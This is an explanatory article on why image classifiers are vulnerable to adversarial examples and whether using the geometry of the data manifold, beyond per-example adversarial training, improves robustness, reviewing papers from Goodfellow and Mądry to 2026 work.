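# Using the global structure of data, rather than local perturbations, to make neural networks robust to adversarial examples

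## What does it mean to use the whole data distribution against adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although its true label has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that hardly perceptible changes to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could cause errors in a second network trained on different data. The standard defence is adversarial training, which finds the worst small change to each training example and trains the model on the changed version. This method searches around one example at a time. Several research groups have proposed also using the shape of the whole distribution from which the examples come.

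Much of the evidence concerns CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual limit lets an attacker change every value by at most 8, so 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. A person would still give the altered picture the same label. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, lists an ordinarily trained network that correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, but 0.0% under attack within the 8/255 limit.

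*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes have such large effects, using only a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are *n* inputs, the weights have average size *m*, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε*mn*. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is about 96*m*, the same as moving one typical input by 96 times its entire range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the weights have size *m*, moving each input by ε in a random direction typically shifts the sum by less than 2*m*. Because the effect depends so heavily on the direction of the change, defences have to handle the worst nearby input, not just a typical one.

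### Training on the worst nearby input

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single expression:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, 𝒟 the distribution of such pairs, and θ the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss *L* is a score that rises as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker chooses the perturbation δ from a set *S* of allowed perturbations. For CIFAR-10, *S* usually contains every δ whose 3,072 entries all lie between −8/255 and 8/255.

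Adding each allowed δ to *x* gives the epsilon-ball around *x*, the set of all inputs within distance ε of that one example. Distance depends on the norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm, which the CIFAR-10 limit uses, is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance.

The inner maximum in the expression finds the most damaging perturbation of one example. The expectation 𝔼 averages that damage over the whole distribution, giving the population robust risk. The outer minimum finds the parameters that make this risk as small as possible. Nobody has the whole distribution, so in practice training minimises the average damage over a finite training set.

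Finding the exact maximum is also out of reach for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats this update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The current version of the input, after *t* steps, is $x^t$. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* records, for each of the 3,072 values, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The function sgn keeps only the sign, so each value moves up or down by the same step size α. The projection Π then pulls any value that has left the epsilon-ball back to its edge. (A single step of size ε from the original input is the fast gradient sign method, an earlier attack by Goodfellow and colleagues.)

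On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the ball and took seven steps of size 2, with ε = 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale. They then updated the network's parameters using the perturbed image instead of the original. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this procedure when the loss is smooth and the search finds a true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

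PGD could in principle miss a much worse point elsewhere in the ball. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would do little better. This is good evidence that PGD searches a single ball well. But it isn't evidence about inputs outside all the balls around the training examples, and much of the case for using the wider distribution depends on those inputs.

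### How researchers score a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried on it. This is an upper bound on the exact figure, since a better attack may succeed where the others failed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing the exact figure is intractable in general. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

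Their standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and one uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Under AutoAttack, a version of the Mądry network has an accuracy of 44.04%.

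Some defences do well on such tests only because they make gradients useless to an attack, without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. For example, if a defence rounds the input values, most tiny changes to the input don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence, and might work around the rounding step. For an unusual defence, this is a much more informative test than a fixed set of attacks.

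### The data manifold, drawn in the plane

Natural images occupy very little of the space of possible images. An image made of 3,072 random values will almost certainly be static. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that natural data lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

In a simple two-dimensional example, every natural input of one class lies on a circle of radius 1. The plane has two dimensions and the circle, being a curve, has one, so the circle's codimension, the difference between the two, is one. At any point on the circle, the tangent direction runs along the curve and the normal direction is perpendicular to it. An on-manifold perturbation moves an input to another point on the circle, while an off-manifold perturbation moves it off the circle.

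Suppose the training set is ten evenly spaced points on the circle, and ε is 0.1. In the ℓ2 norm, the epsilon-ball around each training point is a disc of radius 0.1. (In the ℓ∞ norm it would be a square.) The epsilon-tube is everything within 0.1 of *any* point of the circle, so it is a ring between radii 0.9 and 1.1. The ten discs cover a quarter of the ring's area.

The tube matters because an attacker starts from a new input, which may lie anywhere on the curve. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, therefore count a classifier as robust only if it is correct throughout the tube. They also prove that covering the tube with balls around training examples can require an impractical amount of data.

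The circle example also illustrates their account of where adversarial examples come from. If a second class lies on a circle of radius 3 with the same centre, a decision boundary at radius 2 is as far as possible from both classes and withstands any ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 1. A boundary at radius 1.05 also classifies every point on both circles correctly, but an attacker can cross it from the inner circle with a step of 0.06. Both classifiers have the same ordinary accuracy because it is measured only on points from the circles.

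A tube is useful only up to a certain width. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses a standard quantity called the reach, which is roughly the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, since the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. The reach is smaller when a manifold bends sharply or when parts that are far apart along it come close together in space.

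For real images, the manifold's dimension has to be estimated. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours, since the number of neighbours grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they got 13 using three neighbours and 26 using twenty. If the true dimension lies in that range, the codimension is between 3,046 and 3,059, and nearly every direction in which an attacker could push a CIFAR-10 image would lead off the manifold.

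These estimates call for caution, partly because changing one setting of the method doubles them. Pope and colleagues tested their estimator on artificial images whose dimension they had capped at 10, and it gave a result close to 10. No such check exists for natural images, and they say one cannot be sure that the data resemble points on or near a manifold at all. Assuming a single surface may also be a simplification. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) presents evidence that different classes lie on separate surfaces, often with different dimensions.

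The data manifold is an assumption about data, and nobody observes it directly. Koulakis and Seibold built artificial image collections because the manifold's dimension, curvature and reach can rarely be observed in realistic data. Any method that uses the manifold must therefore work with a substitute, often a generative model, which is trained to produce new samples resembling the data. Many generative models turn a short list of random numbers into an image. Those numbers are coordinates in the model's latent space. Papers in this field also use "latent space" for the space of internal values that a classifier computes on the way to an answer.

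### Three meanings of "global"

The objective of adversarial training already involves the whole distribution, because it is an expectation over 𝒟 and one set of parameters has to serve every example. Only the search for each perturbation is local. Proposals to use "global", "manifold" or "distributional" information change different parts of this objective, so a result for one of them is little evidence about the others.

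One approach is to **move perturbations along the data distribution**, which changes the set *S* so that the network trains on changes that natural data could plausibly undergo. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, contrasts perturbing an input within a small neighbourhood with moving it along natural variation that a separate model has learned from data. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) applies this approach to datasets in which some classes have few examples. It trains a generator for each class and then freezes it. During adversarial training, it estimates how far an input has drifted off the manifold by the distance between the input's internal representation and what the generator can produce, and penalises that distance. Because the generator only approximates a manifold that can't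 be measured directly, its errors become part of the training signal.

One can also **choose perturbations by their effect on a whole distribution**. This keeps the set *S* the same but changes the quantity inside the maximum. In *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that standard adversarial training produces each perturbation separately, ignoring how examples relate to one another. They choose perturbations that make the distribution of perturbed images in the classifier's latent space differ as much as possible from the distribution of clean ones, rather than perturbations that raise the loss on individual images. The search does not use labels, but each perturbed image must still lie within an ℓ∞ epsilon-ball around its own original.

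The simplest option is to **cover more of the distribution with training examples**. This improves the finite sample that stands in for 𝒟 without changing the perturbation set or the loss. In the circle drawing, it means adding more discs to the ring. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 57 papers on how data affect robustness and found that a model needs more training examples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and had been trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The Mądry network's robust accuracy is 44.04%, but the gap can't be attributed to the images alone, because the newer network also has a different and larger architecture.

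Most of these methods, including those of Qian and colleagues and the leaderboard entries that train on synthetic images, still keep their perturbations inside an epsilon-ball, so they differ from "local" training in degree. The small limit is useful because it makes it safe to assume that the label has not changed. An image moved a long way along the data manifold may become a natural-looking picture of something else, and training on it with the old label would teach the network a mistake.

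## What does searching around one training example at a time miss?

At best, adversarial training makes a network correct inside the epsilon-balls around its training examples, but an attacker can reach any point in the epsilon-tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that the balls fill very little of the tube.

They analyse an idealised form of adversarial training in which the resulting classifier gives the correct label to everything within a fixed radius of each training example but may give any label elsewhere. They also assume that each class lies on its own manifold and that the tubes around different classes don't overlap, since no classifier could be correct for both classes where they did. Real images seem to meet this last condition. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured four image datasets and found that their classes lie much farther apart than the usual ε,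 so a classifier that is both accurate and robust can exist in principle.

### How much of the tube the balls cover

Suppose the data manifold *M* has dimension *k* in a space of dimension *d*, and the training set *X* contains |*X*| points on it. In the ℓ2 norm, and for any ε up to the manifold's reach, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}\,X^{\epsilon}}{\mathrm{vol}\,M^{\epsilon}} \;\le\; |X|\cdot\frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{\epsilon^{k}}{\mathrm{vol}_k M}$$

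Here $X^{\epsilon}$ is the union of the balls and $M^{\epsilon}$ is the tube. The term $\mathrm{vol}_k M$ is the manifold's own size, such as the length of a curve or the area of a sheet, and $V_n$ is the volume of an *n*-dimensional ball of radius 1.

The proof compares the volume of the balls with the volume of the tube. The balls together have at most |*X*| times the volume of one *d*-dimensional ball. The tube's volume is at least the manifold's *k*-dimensional volume times the volume of a (*d* − *k*)-dimensional ball, because at every point the tube extends a distance ε in all directions perpendicular to the manifold. If the number of training points stays the same while the codimension grows, the fraction of the tube that the balls cover shrinks towards zero.

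A flat two-dimensional sheet gives a concrete case. Place training points on a square grid so that every point of the sheet is within a distance δ of one of them, and use δ as the radius of both the balls and the tube. The centres of the grid squares are farthest from the training points, so the grid spacing is √2δ and there is one training point for every 2δ² of area. With *k* = 2, the ratio of the two ball volumes is 2π/*d*, and the bound becomes

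$$\frac{2\pi}{d}\cdot\frac{\delta^{2}}{2\delta^{2}}=\frac{\pi}{d}$$

The balls cover at most about 3% of the tube in 100 dimensions, and at most 0.1% in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. They still cover the entire sheet, so a network that classifies every point inside them correctly would make no mistakes on unaltered inputs.

The fraction is so small because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube lies close to its outer edge. At a height *h* off the sheet, the ball around a training point covers only a disc of radius √(δ² − *h*²). In 3,072 dimensions, a typical point in the tube is about 0.9997δ off the sheet, where the disc's radius is about 0.03δ. The training points are 1.41δ apart, so the discs leave most of the tube at that height uncovered.

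This also means that the percentages depend heavily on giving the balls and the tube the same radius. For a flat sheet, balls of radius 1.42δ would cover the whole tube of radius δ in any number of dimensions, because no point of the tube is farther than √2δ from a training point. These larger balls solve the problem as long as they don't reach into another class. With real images, the training examples may be too sparse for balls to cover the tube without doing so.

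### How many more examples ball-based learning needs

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measure that difficulty by comparing ball-based learning with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. They consider two parallel flat sheets of dimension *k*, one for each class, a distance of 2 apart. The best boundary runs halfway between them, so balls of radius 1 are the largest that stay on the correct side.

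Suppose an attacker moves an input a distance ε off its sheet, and the nearest training point of the correct class is a distance δ away along the sheet. The input is then √(ε² + δ²) from that training point. Ball-based learning guarantees the correct label only if this distance is at most 1, which requires δ ≤ √(1 − ε²). The nearest-neighbour classifier is correct as long as that training point is closer than anything on the other sheet, which is at least 2 − ε away. This is guaranteed when δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε), a much weaker condition.

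The number of points needed to cover a *k*-dimensional sheet grows in proportion to 1/δ^*k*. Dividing one requirement by the other gives

$$\frac{|X_{\text{balls}}|}{|X_{\text{neighbours}}|}\;\ge\;2^{k}\left(\frac{1}{1+\epsilon}\right)^{k/2}\;\ge\;2^{k/2}$$

If *k* is 20, which is within the range that Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, ball-based learning needs at least 1,024 times as many examples. For very small ε, the ratio approaches a million. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the gap, because *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) restates the result as holding only up to a constant factor. The gap depends on the manifold's dimension, not its codimension, so it would be the same whether the surrounding space had 21 dimensions or 3,072.

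The result applies when every point on the manifold has a definite label, so it doesn't show that nearest neighbours are robust in general. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proved that where the same input could belong to either class, the robustness of a classifier using a fixed number of neighbours falls to zero as the training set grows without limit.

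### Tests on flat sheets and handwritten digits

To test the theory, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built an artificial dataset called PLANES, which consists of two square sheets, 20 units on each side and 2 units apart. They raise the codimension without changing the sheets by adding dimensions in which every data point is zero. Training points lie on a grid, and test points lie at the centres of the grid squares, as far from the training points as possible.

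Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a small network against PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 1, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats that attack in small steps. With 450 training points, the attacks succeeded at limits below 1, and at smaller limits as the codimension rose. A nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors at any limit. The experiment's design favours this classifier because identical grids of training points on the two sheets place its boundary exactly halfway between them.

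With 450 training points, every part of the sheets is within 1 unit of a training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell repeated the experiment with 1,682 points, which reduces that distance to 0.5, and with 6,498 points, which reduces it to 0.25. The networks became more robust, but only slightly at high codimension. Even with 6,498 points, adversarial training did not match the robustness of nearest neighbours with 450.

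Gaps in coverage can't fully explain this. By the same calculation as before, balls of radius 1 around the 1,682 points cover the whole tube of radius 0.87 in any number of dimensions, and balls of radius 1 around the 6,498 points cover the tube of radius 0.97. Any attack that succeeded at a limit below the corresponding tube radius must therefore have found an error inside a ball, where adversarial training was supposed to have removed it.

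An appendix to the same paper suggests why such errors remained. In a two-dimensional version of PLANES, the gradient of the trained network's loss was almost zero near the data. The version of PGD used in training takes smaller steps when the gradient is smaller, so it often stopped well short of the boundary. The attacks used in testing ignore the gradient's size and did reach it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present this as a case of gradient masking. If they are right, part of the remedy is a stronger search inside each ball, which needs no information about the wider distribution. (The CIFAR-10 procedure of Mądry and colleagues uses only the sign of the gradient, so small gradients would not weaken it in the same way.)

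They also tried MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used BIM to create adversarial examples against a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Nearest neighbours did about as well as the network up to a limit of 0.3. At 0.5, nearest neighbours labelled 78% of the images correctly and the network 0%.

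The attack targeted the network, not the nearest-neighbour classifier, so the 78% doesn't measure that classifier's robust accuracy. No classifier could have a robust accuracy that high when an attacker can change every pixel by 0.5, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, which will be right for only about a tenth of them.

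Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also designed an attack on the nearest-neighbour classifier. It repeatedly finds the closest training examples, then moves the image away from those with the correct label and towards the others. This attack fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the adversarially trained network. However, some of the images it produced had begun to look like a different digit. One started as a 0 and would look like an 8 to most people, but the network still labelled it 0 with 0.91 confidence. The true label may have changed, so it's unclear which classifier was wrong.

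### Replacing the balls with cells

The 2019 paper turns the theory into a training method. It replaces each ball with a Voronoi cell, which contains every input that is closer to one training example than to any other:

$$\mathrm{Vor}(x)=\{x' : \|x-x'\|\le\|z-x'\| \ \text{ for all } z\in X\setminus\{x\}\}$$

Together, the cells fill the entire space, so they cover the whole tube. A cell is narrow where another training example is close and wide where the nearest one is far away, so nobody has to choose ε in advance.

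Checking an exact cell would require comparing the perturbed input with every other training example at every step. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell instead compare it with the ten nearest examples from each of the other classes. They follow the gradient until the next step would bring the input closer to one of those examples than to its starting point. They ignore other examples of the same class because crossing into their cells doesn't change the label.

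The scores they report are accuracies averaged over all attack limits up to a maximum, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Training on balls | Training on cells |
|---|---|---|
| PLANES, codimension 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| PLANES, codimension 500 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On PLANES, the cells scored 0.05 higher at both codimensions, but both methods lost 0.07 as the codimension rose from 10 to 500. If uncovered volume were the main reason for that decline, filling the space with cells should have prevented most of it.

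The improvement on MNIST came mainly from attacks larger than 0.3, the limit Mądry and colleagues had used to train their network. At a limit of 0.4, the cell-trained network was correct on 76.3% of images and the ball-trained network on 2.6%. Enlarging the training balls to 0.4 and training for 150 passes through the data raised the ball-based score from 0.67 to 0.76, most of the way to 0.81, but somewhat reduced accuracy at limits below 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the cell-trained network was less accurate on unaltered images and more accurate under large perturbations, and the two effects cancelled out.

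All of these scores come from the fast gradient sign method and BIM. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ran no attack designed for networks trained on cells, so the true robustness could be considerably lower. Wide cells, unlike small balls, also risk teaching the network wrong labels. The method trains it to label a point halfway between pictures of two classes as the first class, which may no longer be correct.

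### Do the perturbations distort the data?

Another objection is that local search can give the network a distorted picture of the data distribution. PGD moves each example in whatever direction raises the loss, usually towards the network's current decision boundary, which may be poorly placed early in training. Qian and colleagues argue that the perturbed examples then crowd around this boundary and lose the shape of the original data.

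*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) made a similar argument earlier and described two kinds of distortion. Where the decision boundary is close to the data manifold, the perturbations tilt the data towards the boundary. Where the boundary is far away, they pull the data inwards and shrink the manifold. This paper too proposes choosing perturbations without labels.

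Qian and colleagues support their argument mainly with a two-dimensional toy example. They draw two classes of points, perturb them with several methods, and show the boundary that each method produces after training. PGD destroys the visible shape of the classes, while their own perturbations largely preserve it and lead to a smoother boundary. The example illustrates the mechanism, but it can't show how much distortion occurs in images, because a plane has almost none of the off-manifold directions that dominate in image space.

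The objection is also doubtful in theory, because Danskin's theorem, which justifies training on the worst point in each ball, doesn't require the perturbed examples to resemble the data. The boundary moves after every update and the attack restarts from the original images, so distortions don't accumulate from one step to the next. The objection holds only if the distortion harms performance on *new* examples, and the toy figure provides little evidence of that for real images.

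### What networks do outside the balls

The coverage theorem does not determine what a classifier does in the uncovered part of the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell say that adversarial examples will remain if the method "behaves arbitrarily outside" the balls. But trained networks interpolate rather than behave arbitrarily, so what they learn around one example affects their outputs elsewhere.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 searches only images whose 3,072 values are all within 8 levels of the same training image's, and few test images can be that close. Yet in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that their attack succeeded on only 37.9% of the test images that an adversarially trained network had classified correctly. The network was robust around most of the others even though training had never searched there.

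The same work is some of the best evidence that distance from the training data still matters. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each test image was from its five nearest training images in a classifier's latent space. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images, attacks tended to succeed more often on test images that were farther away.

They then altered MNIST images in ways that leave the digit easy to read. Reducing the contrast to 70% and then brightening every pixel by the same amount lowered accuracy only from 98.2% to 98.1%. But the attack success rate rose from 9.7% to 99.95%, even when they reduced the attack limit in proportion to the contrast. The network had learned to recognise these digits without becoming robust to attacks on them.

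However, distance may not be the full explanation. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the contrast to 70% without the extra brightening, attacks under the reduced limit succeeded on 82% of images, yet the distances to the training set hardly changed. Either latent distance measures coverage poorly, or the network relied on something specific to the original contrast.

A network can also come close to the theorem's worst case. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) constructs a classifier that memorises the correct label inside every training ball and matches an ordinary, non-robust classifier everywhere else. It is accurate on new images but robust only on the training set. The paper shows that a neural network needs relatively few extra parameters to represent this classifier, whereas full robustness can require a number that grows exponentially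 with the input dimension.

Li and Li also prove that adversarial training leads a two-layer network to this kind of solution on a particular type of artificial data. In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network correctly classified 98.5% of unaltered test inputs. Its robust accuracy was 100% on the training examples but 17.5% on the test examples. The CIFAR-10 example that Li and Li discuss falls between this case and full robustness, with a robust test accuracy of nearly 50%.

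*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) shows that networks memorise part of the training set in practice. The experiment shuffled the labels of examples that the paper classes as unlearnable, then trained a standard image network on the full set with PGD. The network reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled examples, so it had learned to give wrong labels throughout the balls around them. Its robust accuracy on test images followed the same course during training as it did when those labels were correct. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable examples severely reduced robust accuracy on test images. Covering more of the tube therefore helps only if what the network learns from the new balls applies elsewhere.

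Results at different attack limits also count against using volume to measure robustness. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy deteriorates less during training at 2/255 than at larger limits. Volume might suggest the opposite, because the covered fraction in the coverage theorem is proportional to ε^*k*. If *k* is 20, reducing the limit from 8/255 to 2/255 divides that fraction by about a trillion. But it is easier to achieve robustness within the smaller tube, and interpolation seems to be enough to handle much more of it.

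Interpolation can also extend a label to inputs that no longer belong to its class. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes a search that moves a photograph of a goose towards pictures of other classes while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high. Adversarially trained networks stayed confident across large regions well beyond the limit used in training, much like the MNIST image that looked like an 8 but kept the label 0. These networks make systematic errors outside the balls.

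A few recent papers study this wider behaviour directly. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) analyses classifiers that solve the adversarial training problem exactly, and does not let them assign arbitrary labels outside the balls. It relates the error in the boundary to how far the training sample is from the true distribution. This fits the intuition behind the coverage argument, but the analysis applies to ideal solutions, not to the networks that training finds.

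*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of the set of inputs that a real network assigns to a class, and compares it with the dimension of natural images. Among CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, those with a lower dimension tended to have higher robust accuracy. Even for the most robust networks, the dimension was about 250 by one estimator, compared with about 10 for natural images, and about 150 by another, compared with about 24. Nobody had trained these networks to reduce that dimension, so the correlation doesn't show whether doing so would make them more robust.

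## Do adversarial examples lie on the data manifold or off it?

Natural data determine a classifier's outputs only on the data manifold. Classifiers that agree everywhere on the manifold can still differ greatly in robustness, as *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) points out. The two boundaries in the circle example differ in this way.

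If adversarial examples lie off the manifold, collecting more natural data may do little to remove them. A model of the manifold would help, because a defence could use it to train the classifier to ignore movements away from the manifold, or to move inputs back onto it before classification. If adversarial examples lie on the manifold, they are natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and moving inputs onto the manifold leaves them unchanged. A model of the manifold could still help to find these mistakes for training, but the benefit should be higher accuracy on ordinary inputs.

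Nearly every direction leads off the manifold, so the useful question is how much of a perturbation points along it and how much points away. These amounts should be compared with those for random noise, because even random noise is nearly perpendicular to the manifold. On average, a random change to a CIFAR-10 image has only 0.7% of its squared length along a 20-dimensional surface.

### How squarely attacks leave the manifold

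Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset called FONTS, whose manifold is known. A program generates the images by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Each image has 784 pixels, but for a given letter and typeface, just six numbers determine every pixel.

Stutz and colleagues attacked networks with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 0.3, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. For each adversarial example, they then searched for the closest image on the manifold with the same letter and typeface. The closest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold about equalled the length of the perturbation. They got a similar result on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through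 its 50 nearest neighbours.

They also give a theoretical reason why attacks leave the manifold. If a well-trained network's loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold near an input, moving along the manifold does not change the loss. The gradient then has no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold at a right angle. The argument assumes that the loss is constant along the manifold near the input, which is false wherever the network is unsure about natural inputs.

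The distances alone don't show that attacks are biased toward directions off the manifold. A random perturbation would also move an example away from the manifold by nearly the perturbation's full length, because less than 1% of its squared length would lie along the six FONTS directions, and about 6% along the 50 directions used for EMNIST.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured angles instead. They trained networks to separate two concentric circles, added empty dimensions as they had for PLANES, and attacked the networks with a single gradient step of ℓ2 length 1. They measured the angle between each perturbation and the normal space, which contains all directions perpendicular to the circle. The last column below gives the share expected for random directions.

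| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, the attack strongly favours normal directions. At codimension 500, the closest of the four to the case of images, it favours them slightly less than random noise does. High codimension still helps the attacker. The data never vary in the added dimensions, so training on them leaves the weights attached to those dimensions at their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit.

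Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, made the comparison with chance on real images. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Slightly changing each number in the code shows which directions run along the manifold. The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet, whose photographs had 150,528 values each at the size they used.

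| Dataset | Length of a perturbation divided by its on-manifold part | Same ratio for random directions | Distance an on-manifold attack needs, relative to an unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

Adversarial perturbations were more perpendicular to the manifold than random directions only on CIFAR-10, and the difference there was small. But compared with an unrestricted attack, an attack that had to stay on the approximate manifold needed a perturbation about four to six times as long, while an attack that had to leave it needed one only 1% to 3% longer.

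These results are consistent if the network is roughly linear near each image. If a fifth of the gradient's length lies along the manifold, an attacker confined to the manifold must perturb the image five times as far to have the same effect. Off-manifold attacks are easier mainly because far more directions point off the manifold than along it. By this estimate, a network that ignored every off-manifold direction, but was otherwise unchanged, would withstand perturbations about four to six times as large.

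That would be a large improvement, but the estimate is rough. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while a typical adversarial perturbation was about 0.3 long. Shamir and colleagues therefore measured the manifold's directions at a point much farther from the image than the adversarial examples were.

### Why networks react to off-manifold changes

Li and colleagues call the tendency of gradients to point away from the manifold "gradient leaking". They approximated the manifold with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions *v*₁, *v*₂, … in which a dataset varies most, in order. For a gradient *g*, they calculated the share of its squared length in the first *d* directions:

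$$\alpha_d(g)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(g^{\top}v_i)^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

On CIFAR-10, the first 300 directions hold 97% of the variation in the images, but only 4.0% of the gradient in one ordinarily trained network and 5.6% in another. Both shares are below the 9.8% expected by chance, so these gradients are unusually weak in the directions where images vary most. The first 800 directions hold 27% and 35% of the gradient, compared with 26% expected by chance. The gradient is therefore unusually strong in directions 301 to 800, where images vary a little. This supports another suggestion by Li and colleagues, that networks rely on small-scale features such as textures.

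The share in the main directions was highest after the first pass through the training data and then fell. Li and colleagues infer that networks first learn large-scale features and later learn small-scale ones that improve accuracy but reduce robustness.

They tested this idea by removing everything outside the first 300 directions from the training images, then adding strong random noise in the next ten so that the network could not use those either. They left the test images unchanged. The table shows the results for one CIFAR-10 network, along with those for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training.

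| Training | Error on unaltered images | Gradient share in the first 300 directions | Mean ℓ2 perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 4% | 0.090 |
| Small-scale features removed | 16.5% | 94% | 0.308 |
| TRADES | 21.2% | 42% | 0.664 |

Removing the small-scale features more than tripled the perturbation that an attack needed, so these features contribute to the vulnerability. But TRADES was about twice as robust as the model without them, even though its gradient leaked much more. Li and colleagues suggest that their measure misses weaknesses along the manifold, and that a flat set of directions is a crude model of the manifold.

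Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. When the method was combined with a different loss function, its accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 was 43.9% against ten steps of PGD and 29.2% against fifty. For a standard adversarially trained network, the same change in the attack lowered accuracy only from 50.5% to 48.9%. Testing with only ten steps had therefore made the method look much more robust than it was.

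Shamir and colleagues propose the dimpled manifold model to explain how training produces this sensitivity. In this model, the decision boundary starts in a random position and training quickly pulls it close to the manifold. The boundary then slowly forms shallow dimples, passing just below the examples of one class and just above those of the other. Shallower dimples require less bending, so training tends to produce outputs that change steeply as an input leaves the manifold. A tiny step off the manifold is therefore enough to change the label.

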